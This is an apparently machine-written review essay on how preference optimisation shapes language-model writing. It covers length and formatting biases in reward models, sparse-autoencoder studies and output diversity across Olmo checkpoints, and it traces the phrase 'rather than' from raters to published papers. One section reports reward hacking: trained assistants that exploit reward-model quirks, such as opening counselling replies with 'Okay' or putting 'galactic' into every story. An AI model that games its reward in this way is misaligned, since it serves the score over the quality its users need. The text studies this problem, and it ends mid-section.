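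Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, identify length explicitly. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, and the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An additional loss separates them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,n)\big|-\rho(r_L,n)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score does not correlate with length at all. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

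Because AI judges often favour long answers, *ODIN* trained many models with each method and compared the best scores each method achieved at a given length. It tested the KL penalty, limits on the size of PPO's updates, a cap on the reward and a length penalty. Tuning these carefully helped somewhat, though a stronger KL penalty lowered scores as well as shortening answers. The two-output reward model did better than all of them, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm.

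These corrections mostly assume that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this assumption by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the score climbed steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token therefore corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones. Removing the correlation between length and reward, as *ODIN* does, can still leave a bias towards medium lengths, because a score that peaks there can have zero correlation with length. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, *ODIN* shifted the choice of answers towards medium lengths.

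Their own method alternates between fitting the curve and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. They then used each reward model to label the same 8,000 pairs and trained the same SFT model on each set of labels with DPO. The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The win rates are against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Tokens after DPO | Win rate |
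|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The prompts, answers and starting model were the same in every row, and only the verdicts differed. Changing the verdicts shortened the average answer by 80 tokens, and by 78 tokens with Google's Gemma 2 9B.

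### Whether longer answers are better because they say more

A longer answer often contains more information, though all this work treats length as a bias. Singhal and colleagues grant that rewarding length may be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues note that people tend to rate thorough explanations above vague short ones, and sometimes ask for detail.

In one multiple-choice example from *A Long Way to Go*, the model had to choose which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before RLHF, it picked paper cups and plastic cups and gave no reason. Afterwards, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails and added a paragraph of explanation. The explanation is muddled, attributing the separation to a force between the two metals, but few readers would prefer the earlier, shorter answer.

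The objection does reveal a weakness in how these studies measure the effect of length. Singhal and colleagues compare answers within bins of similar length, so they count any improvement that needs more space as an effect of length. The corrections to reward models are also designed to produce a quality score unrelated to length, but people's preferences may well depend partly on it.

Added content doesn't fully explain why answers grew longer, though. If it did, removing the reward for length should have made them worse. On Stack, balancing the data gave shorter answers that the judges preferred. Zhao and colleagues' models also improved as their answers shrank, and Park and colleagues found large differences in quality between answers of the same length. The judges in these experiments were AI models, which tend to favour length more than people do, so their preference for shorter answers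 is more persuasive.

On WebGPT and RLCD, judges preferred ordinary RLHF to most of the countermeasures. They may have favoured longer answers for their length, or the shorter answers may have been worse. Probably some of the extra length was useful and some was padding, in proportions that depend on the data.

### A few hundred pairs about formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traced a formatting bias from the preference pairs to the reward model and then to the assistant. In Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of losing ones, and 39% contained lists, compared with 32%. The gap for bold type was much wider in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, where 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing ones contained it. These are raw percentages, so the gaps arise partly because some models both format more and answer better.

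To test AI judges and reward models more cleanly, the researchers took answers with a given feature, removed it, and had the models compare the two versions. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | over 70% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
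| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo also favoured exclamation marks, links and openings such as "Sure". The reward models agreed on bold type but on little else. Arena voters showed no clear preference for emojis or links.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that differed only in how much of this bias their data contained. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every answer with the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without the formatting.

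| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500. So few pairs can have a large effect because the two answers in each differ only in formatting, and because no other pair in the filtered data shows the opposite preference. In ordinary data, formatting is mixed with other differences, so it would probably take more pairs to produce the same effect.

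The bias carried over to the assistants' answers. The simplest case is best-of-N, which needs no further training. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of answers containing bold type rose from 42.8% for a single answer to 51.9% for the best of 256, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B that hardly ever used bold type, and trained it in three ways with the same reward model. Offline and online DPO used the same 60,000 prompts in total. In offline DPO, the SFT model writes all the answers before training, while in online DPO, the model being trained writes new answers in each of three rounds.

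| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Almost none of the answers used in offline DPO contain bold type, so the reward model can rarely favour it. Online DPO makes bold type more common with each round, which gives the reward model more chances to favour it in the next. The researchers also reset the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty no longer counted earlier changes. At the optimum, three such rounds would multiply a feature's odds by $\exp(3\delta/\beta)$, the same as a single round with a KL penalty one-third as strong.

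There was no online run with an unbiased reward model, so the table can't show how much of the growth came from the added pairs. Some of it would probably have happened anyway. In a separate offline experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, both formats became more common even when no biased pairs were added to the reward model's data. Another group had trained the same SFT model using online DPO and a reward model based on a larger collection of preference data. The resulting model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, though nobody had deliberately added a bias.

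Deleting every pair that contains the formats removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model. Adapting the two-output method from *ODIN* worked better, lowering the win rate of bold versions from 89% to 50.5% and of list versions from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

### Preference optimisation through readable features

Counting bold type and lists only covers formats that researchers think to count. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to observe what preference optimisation changes inside a model, using the readable features that sparse autoencoders pick out. They froze two Gemma 2 models that Google had already trained as assistants, and added a small network that could only turn such features up or down at one layer. They then trained this network on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores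 an answer by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model.

A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concern things like Markdown, lists and punctuation, while alignment features concern honesty, safety and ethics. After training, style features made up a much larger share of the active features, and the share of alignment features fell by about half. To see which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adjustments to each group and measured the preference loss, where lower is better. They also trained new networks that could not adjust the style features.

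| Preference loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| Trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style adjustments undid 58% of the improvement, compared with 1% for the alignment adjustments. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training treats style as a proxy for quality. That fits the smaller model's results well, but in the larger model more than half of the improvement remained with both groups switched off, so most of it must have come from features in neither group.

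The networks trained without style features did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the smaller model, but only from 62.1 to 62.8 for the larger. Performance in mathematics fell for the smaller model and improved for the larger.

The trained models could barely write. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% before training to 0.2%, and reached only 5.6% when training left style features unchanged. Ferrao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a KL penalty, which would have stopped the network from pushing style features to extremes. The sorting of features was also only moderately reliable, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.76 with human labels. The experiment therefore shows that style features offer an easy way to fit the preference pairs, but it is a poor guide to what a usable assistant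 learns from them.

### Penalties that follow the model

All these corrections require a list of biases before training starts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) builds the list during training instead. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the assistant's answers and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It describes each habit as a rule, and an AI judge checks every new answer against the current rules. An answer loses half a point from its reward-model score for each rule it breaks. The system drops a rule when sampled answers no longer break it.

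The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. In runs that used only the reward model, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of these runs, nearly all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The reward model scores each answer separately, and neither word does any harm in a single answer.

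Training in longer conversations, where the reward model could see the assistant's earlier replies, did not solve the problem. The reward model's score kept rising, while reply quality on a separate test first improved and then declined.

The evolving penalties helped. In counselling, the test score with the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The largest difference was on a scale for natural, unformulaic communication, where scores near the end were 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them. The language model that suggested the rules also did the scoring, but two other AI judges gave similar results.

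For example, when a client said that irritation "kinda took over", the model trained on the reward model alone recapped the week, bolded several phrases and offered a bulleted list of exercises. The model trained with penalties asked what the client had done or felt as the irritation built up.

### Whether one habit replaces another

The system added 20 rules over the 200 steps of the counselling run. Early rules dealt with long restatements of the client's words and with several questions in one reply. Later ones covered menus of options, dashes between nearly every clause and needless reassurance. The model may have developed a new habit each time it lost an old one, but the list would also have grown steadily if all the habits had been spreading together from the start, because the system could add at most one rule at a time.

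The model trained without penalties also had these habits. Its replies broke more than four of the 20 rules on average, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties. The penalties therefore reduced the total number of habits, at least among those the system had found.

Correcting the reward model beforehand was less successful. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs that ranked a reply breaking no rules above one breaking at least one, added them to the original set of about 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained an assistant with it, the test score again rose and then fell. A run that combined the new reward model with evolving penalties produced 15 rules, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first set.

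The published lists support this only in part. Both lists include asking several questions in one reply, restating the client's words, offering menus of options and explaining the clinical rationale at length, so the extra pairs had not removed some of the habits they targeted. Other habits are new, including a curt sign-off such as "Night." The original rules had mostly punished wordiness, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue brevity.

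OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. The model's preference for bold type weakened, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. In the larger Gemma model, switching off the style adjustments after training raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21, whereas training without style features from the start gave a loss of 2.62. Without style features, the optimisation used other features that fitted the preference pairs almost as well.

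## Comparing the same model before and after each training stage

Experiments that alter a reward show what preference optimisation can do to a model's writing. To find out what it did in a developer's own training run, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They give the same prompts to a copy from before a training stage and a copy from after it. Both copies have the same size, design and original training text, so any difference between their answers comes from the training in between or from how the researchers prompted them.

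Many developers release only the base model and the finished assistant, which usually has "Instruct" in its name. Comparing these models shows the combined effect of SFT, preference optimisation and often RLVR, so researchers can't safely attribute the difference to preference optimisation alone.

A stage's apparent effect depends on what came before it, even when there is a checkpoint from every stage. Suppose that raters' preferences multiply the odds of a habit by 100. A habit that starts in 1% of answers ends up in about 50%. If SFT has already raised its frequency to 90%, the same preferences raise it only to 99.9%, and nearly all of the increase appears to come from SFT.

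### Grammar before and after post-training

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of grammar. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Six models read the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers compared each model's text with the second passage, the author's own continuation, so the texts being compared had nearly the same topic and genre. They dropped every text for which at least one model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

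They described the passages using 66 features from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied how grammar varies between kinds of speech and writing. Some features are simple, such as average word length, and others are grammatical constructions, such as present participial clauses and nominalisations. A present participial clause has an "-ing" verb and usually no subject of its own, as in "Bush served two terms, leaving office in 2009". A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, as when "Voters re-elected Bush" becomes "Bush's re-election".

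The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o departed furthest from human writing:

| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate, with the human rate as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | Bush served two terms, **leaving office in 2009**. | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | **That Bush won twice** is well known. | 2.6 |
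| Nominalisation | Bush's **re-election** came in 2004. | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | The campaign was **long and bitter**. | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | Bush **was re-elected** in 2004. | about 0.5 |

A GPT-4o sentence about a wrestling match has two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The constructions at the top of the table pack a lot of information into each sentence. That suits an academic article, but the models wrote this way even when continuing speech or fiction.

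The Llama 3 base models used these features at rates much closer to the human ones, so post-training must have contributed a good deal to the dense style of the Instruct versions. Size made little difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which also covers Gemma and Qwen models, reports that every model used more participial clauses and nominalisations than human writers did in every kind of writing, except when Qwen models wrote stories.

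Post-training doesn't explain every grammatical quirk of model text. All the Llama 3 models, including the base versions, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used words like "barely" and "nearly" less often. These differences were therefore present before post-training and remained after it. Both GPT-4o models differed from people in the opposite direction.

The base models' text also differed from human text. A simple classifier that adds up the features distinguished base Llama text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the other models. A more flexible classifier, which can use combinations of features, did about as well on the base models as on the others.

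Reinhart and colleagues attribute the dense style to "instruction tuning", meaning all the training that turns Llama's base models into assistants. They suggest that GPT-4o and Llama differ because their raters had different preferences or because their developers trained them on different tasks, but the companies have not documented the process well enough to tell. The study provides good evidence that post-training changed Llama's grammar, but no evidence about which stage changed it.

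*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) disputes even the first of these conclusions. It measured how far 17 models diverge from ordinary text on 24 features, and in all four pairs of base and Instruct models, the two diverged by statistically indistinguishable amounts. But a total like this counts departures in every direction, so a base model and its Instruct version can be equally far from human text for different reasons. For example, one of the Llama base models in Reinhart and colleagues' study repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text, a departure from human writing that is unrelated to participial clauses.

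### How much comes from the prompt

Researchers usually prompt each model in the format it was built for. A base model gets plain text to continue, and an assistant gets a request inside a template that marks the user's turn, so the prompt changes along with the model.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and assistants the same human-written openings from five kinds of text. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, and measured recognisable style with AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Because the base models' texts are also machine-written, these detectors seem to respond mainly to something that post-training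 adds.

The researchers then repeated the test on three pairs of models, giving the assistant and the base model in each pair the same raw-text prompt. The assistants' detection rate was still higher than the base models', by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt therefore accounts for some of the original difference, but how much seems to vary a lot between models. The control is imperfect because the assistants wrote noticeably worse without their usual template.

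Detectors may be better at recognising the style of assistants, so a low detection rate does not mean that base models write like people. Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each text appears word for word in a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, human continuations overlapped with the collection most, followed by those of base models and then assistants. This agrees with the detector results, though it again applies to post-training as a whole.

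### The early evidence on variety

Researchers have more often separated the stages by measuring variety. If a model develops strong habits, its answers should become more alike, so a loss of variety is an indirect sign of them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarising Reddit posts. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the researchers calculated three measures:

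- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the distance between sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings
- how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other

In slides about the study, Kirk and Mediratta label these as diversity of form, of topic or content, and of logic.

RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike on the first two measures but hardly changed the third. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. Kirk and colleagues take this second result as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the input.

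The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, and the selected summaries varied at least as much between posts as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's scoring alone therefore can't explain the narrowing. However, choosing from 16 candidates is fairly mild optimisation, and stronger selection might have narrowed the text as well.

A stronger KL penalty made the summaries of each post both less varied and worse. The loss of variety is also surprising, because a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Kirk and colleagues do not explain it.

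On general instructions, early tests found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures work best on short texts of similar length. The training data may also explain the result. People wrote the Reddit summaries used for SFT, but the example answers to general instructions came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Training on one model's answers may have left little variety for RLHF to remove.

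The diversity comparison began with the SFT model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked each stage of training and found that SFT and RLHF differ in how they affect the variety of the model's next-token predictions and the variety of its finished answers.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 allows a much fuller comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released its training data along with a checkpoint from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. They fall into three groups:

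- Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct, which answers directly. Its SFT data has about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- RL-Zero, for which the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

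Each checkpoint gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to summaries and stories. The table shows the change in average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
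| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of variety in both full versions. DPO removed 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct. Think had less variety left by that stage, but DPO also removed a smaller share of it, about 11% compared with 37% for Instruct.

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but the developers started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the wider set of examples raised that to 62%, so imitation doesn't always make a model less varied. The effect seems to depend on how varied the examples are and how narrow the model already is.

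Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for the unequal effect of DPO, which is that Think's answers were already so alike that DPO had little difference to act on. That is plausible, but the two versions were also trained on different preference pairs. Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. No checkpoint combines one version's SFT with the other's preference pairs, so the study can't separate the two causes.

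RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning with checked answers need not remove much variety, but its answers were also considerably worse. On school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models got 50–61% right on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The comparison doesn't include a model that went straight from text prediction to preference optimisation, so it can't show how much variety DPO removes without SFT first.

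Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 57–64% of the loss remained on mathematics, less than 10% on one programming test, and 83% on instructions with strict format requirements.

### Varied words and similar answers

Most of these figures concern meaning, but the wording did not become less varied overall. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied words. Reinforcement learning, however, made the wording more uniform again on nearly all tasks.

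I would be wrong to infer from this that style stayed varied.

The count classes "leaving office in 2009" and "evading Show's heavy blows" as entirely different, although both are participial clauses. A model could therefore begin every sentence with the same grammatical structure and still score well. Base models also tend to repeat themselves, which lowers their count, so part of the increase may come from reduced repetition.

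The newer work partly supports the findings of Kirk and colleagues. Preference optimisation reduced variety further after SFT, and for Instruct the reduction on summaries, the task Kirk and colleagues had studied, was among the largest. But SFT, whose contribution they had not measured, reduced variety more. The newer work gives less support to their finding that wording became less varied, though the two studies compare different stages and use different training algorithms.

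Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found that the change was split more evenly between the training stages. They gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of published stories and measured how much the topic shifts between consecutive sentences varied in size in each continuation. Human writers dwell on one thing and then jump to another, so their shifts vary in size. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's shifts varied 8% less than the human writers' did. The gap was 15% after SFT and about 22% by the end of training.

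SFT thus added about 7 points, and the later stages together added about 7 more. The second figure is more trustworthy because Li and colleagues had to change the prompt format between the base model and the SFT model but not afterwards. They also caution that the comparison shows at which stage the changes occurred, but not which data or rewards caused them. The measure reflects content as well as form, since it depends on what the sentences are about.

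### Which habits appear at which stage

Measuring a loss of variety does not identify which habits a model has acquired. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 25 properties of answers, including headings, lists, vocabulary and stock openings such as "That's a great question". They calculated how far apart the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 were after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR.

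Qiu and colleagues also tested the two base models, which needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer questions reliably. They tried examples with lists and bold type, and the same examples with that formatting removed. An AI judge discarded about 9% of the base models' answers as unusable with the formatted examples, but 24% and 18% with the plain ones. Because the base models' behaviour depended so much on the examples, the researchers treat these models only as a reference and draw their conclusions from the later checkpoints.

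| Difference between the two models | How it changed after SFT |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding distance) | Fell from 0.252 to 0.172 with DPO, then to 0.164 with RLVR |
| Shared wording | Wording became more similar |
| Use of headings | Larger by the end of RLVR |
| Stock openings and closings | Larger by the end of RLVR |
| Number of list items per 100 words | Smaller by the end of RLVR |
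| Variety of vocabulary | Grew with DPO, then shrank with RLVR |

DPO reduced the distance in meaning by 32%, and RLVR reduced it by another 5%. Both models come from the Allen Institute, so similar training data may explain some of the convergence. Embedding distance is also a poor measure of form. People's ratings of how similar pairs of answers were in form correlated at only 0.14 with embedding similarity, which was not statistically significant.

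Many of the differences in form became pronounced during SFT, and the later stages increased some and reduced others. The two models could move further apart in their use of headings during DPO even if it taught both the same preference. Suppose one model uses headings in 5% of its answers after SFT and the other in 30%, and DPO multiplies the odds of using them by five in both. The shares become 21% and 68%, and the gap grows from 25 points to 47.

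### Whether supervised fine-tuning sets the style

These results lend some support to a rival account, in which a model acquires its style during SFT by imitating answers that other assistants wrote, and preference optimisation only sharpens that style. The account fits Think, which lost most of its variety in SFT and almost none in DPO. It also fits the stock openings and headings that became pronounced during SFT, and the recovery in variety when Instruct learned from a wider set of examples.

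The account must be true in one sense, because preference optimisation can only work with answers the SFT model could already have given. But in the training experiments described earlier, online DPO made bold type common in a model that had hardly ever used it, and changing only the verdicts on a fixed set of answers made a model write much shorter answers. So preferences can determine length and layout even when SFT is the same.

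The evidence on grammar is less conclusive. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues counted participial clauses or nominalisations, so the patterns that Reinhart and colleagues found in Llama could come mostly from SFT, mostly from preference optimisation, or from both.

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with RLHF before their answers became training examples for Olmo 3. If OpenAI's raters had liked a certain kind of opening, Olmo 3 could have learned it by imitating those answers, and anyone comparing Olmo's checkpoints would attribute it to SFT. The rival account may therefore be right about the stage at which a model acquires its style, even if human preferences are the original cause.

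The labels can also mislead in the other direction, because DPO can be closer to imitation than its name implies. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and marks the stronger model's answer as chosen. No rater has to compare the two. DPO on such pairs teaches the model to write more like the stronger model, so the 23 points that Instruct lost in DPO are weak evidence about human raters' taste.

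A better test would train copies of one base model on example answers from different sources, some human and some from assistants, and then train each copy on several sets of preference pairs. Anand and colleagues call for this kind of controlled training with a fixed base model. The test would show whether raters' preferences lead the copies to the same style or whether each copy keeps the style of its examples.

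Comparing open models before and after each training stage might not show the effects of commercial training. *Not X, but When* (2026) found one Mandarin contrast construction far less often in 12 open checkpoints than in commercial models, so some habits of commercial models may depend on training that open models never received.

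## One construction traced from raters to published papers

Researchers have looked for contrast constructions in preference data, reward models, checkpoints and published text, so these constructions link kinds of evidence that otherwise concern different features. Readers also complain about them. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, cites an OpenAI product manager who concedes that ChatGPT overuses them, and reports that nobody seems to know for certain why models favour them.

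Most of the evidence comes from two studies from October 2026. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tracks the phrase "rather than" in English research papers, and *Not X, but When* tracks the Mandarin *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in answers to Chinese prompts. In both studies, several evaluators favoured the construction. Their results differ on whether preference optimisation makes it more common, even though both tested the same open model.

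### The rise of "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019, before researchers commonly used AI to write, with 1,821 from January to September 2026. "Rather than" appeared in 36% of the earlier papers and 94% of the later ones. The table gives uses per 1,000 words for this phrase and five related patterns.

| Pattern | 2019 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
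| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 7.4 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 4.1 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 | 1.5 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 | 1.3 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.6 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

The automatic search for "X, not Y" matched many phrases in the 2019 papers that weren't contrasts. After correcting for this, the rise is about tenfold. "Instead of", which means much the same as "rather than", became less common, so a general fondness for contrasts can't fully explain the rise.

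The researchers also gave language models the titles and abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked for the full text. For the 2019 titles, the real papers contained 0.11 uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced 0.08, while the newer GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol produced 1.62 and 1.98. Three recent Claude models, tested on a subset of the titles, produced between 0.72 and 0.89. The rise could have happened because many authors in 2026 wrote with the help of such models, but nobody can tell how much of a given paper a model wrote.

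The construction has also become more common in company documents. Fortune (2026) reports that *Barron's* found "it's not X, it's Y" in 49 corporate documents in 2023 and 208 in 2025. The phrase doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, and the brokerage Schwab told *Barron's* that a person had written the example from its documents.

### What raters chose

Zamaraeva and colleagues then examined four public collections of preference pairs. For each pattern they fitted

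$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(b\,(f_A-f_B)+c\,\log(n_A/n_B)\big)$$

where $f$ is 1 if an answer contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is the answer's length. The odds ratio, $\exp(b)$, is the factor by which the pattern multiplies an answer's odds of winning against an answer of the same length that lacks it.

| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
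|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the AI judges did. An odds ratio of 1.37 means the answer with the phrase wins 58% of the time, and a ratio of 1.09 means it wins 52% of the time.

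In the theory of RLHF, $b$ corresponds to δ, the amount that a feature adds to the reward. Suppose the phrase itself caused these votes and appears in 1% of answers before training. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would raise its share to about 19% with HelpSteer2's raters, 8% with HelpSteer3's and 2.3% with Tülu 3's judge.

Those figures are probably too high, because the comparison controls only for length. An answer that weighs two options is more likely to contain "rather than", and raters may have liked the weighing.

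The odds ratios are also poor predictors of which patterns spread. HelpSteer's raters liked "instead of" about as much as "rather than", but researchers now use "instead of" less than they did in 2019. All four collections favoured "not only X but Y", but its use rose by only half. These collections cover general questions put to assistants, so preferences about scientific prose may differ, as may those in companies' private data.

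### One sentence in three versions

To isolate the phrase, Zamaraeva and colleagues edited single sentences and scored the versions with reward models. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from the papers and made two further versions of each. For a sentence about President Bush, the three versions could be:

- as written: "Bush served two terms rather than one."
- with a neutral clause: "Bush served two terms in the 2000s."
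- with no clause: "Bush served two terms."

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the neutral clauses, which contained no contrast and were within one word of the original clauses in length. Four Skywork V2 reward models scored each version as a reply to a user who gave the preceding sentence and asked for the next one.

| Reward model | Gain from adding a neutral clause | Further gain from "rather than" | Original beats neutral clause |
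|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.62 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.33 | 1.13 | 70% |

More than half of the clause's gain in reward came from the added text alone. The rest is still substantial. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 0.26 means raters would choose the original over the neutral version 56% of the time, and a gain of 1.13 means 76%. Differences in how positive the versions sounded did not explain the gain.

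However, this control has a weakness. Claude had to invent the neutral clause for a finished sentence, so it may fit less well than the original clause, which was part of what the author wanted to say, and score lower for that reason.

The results also differed by period. For sentences from 2019, only two of the four reward models scored the original clearly higher than the neutral version. If the phrase "rather than" raised the score by itself, it should have done so in the older sentences too. The way writers now use the phrase may therefore contribute to the score.

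### The effect of an instruction to be honest

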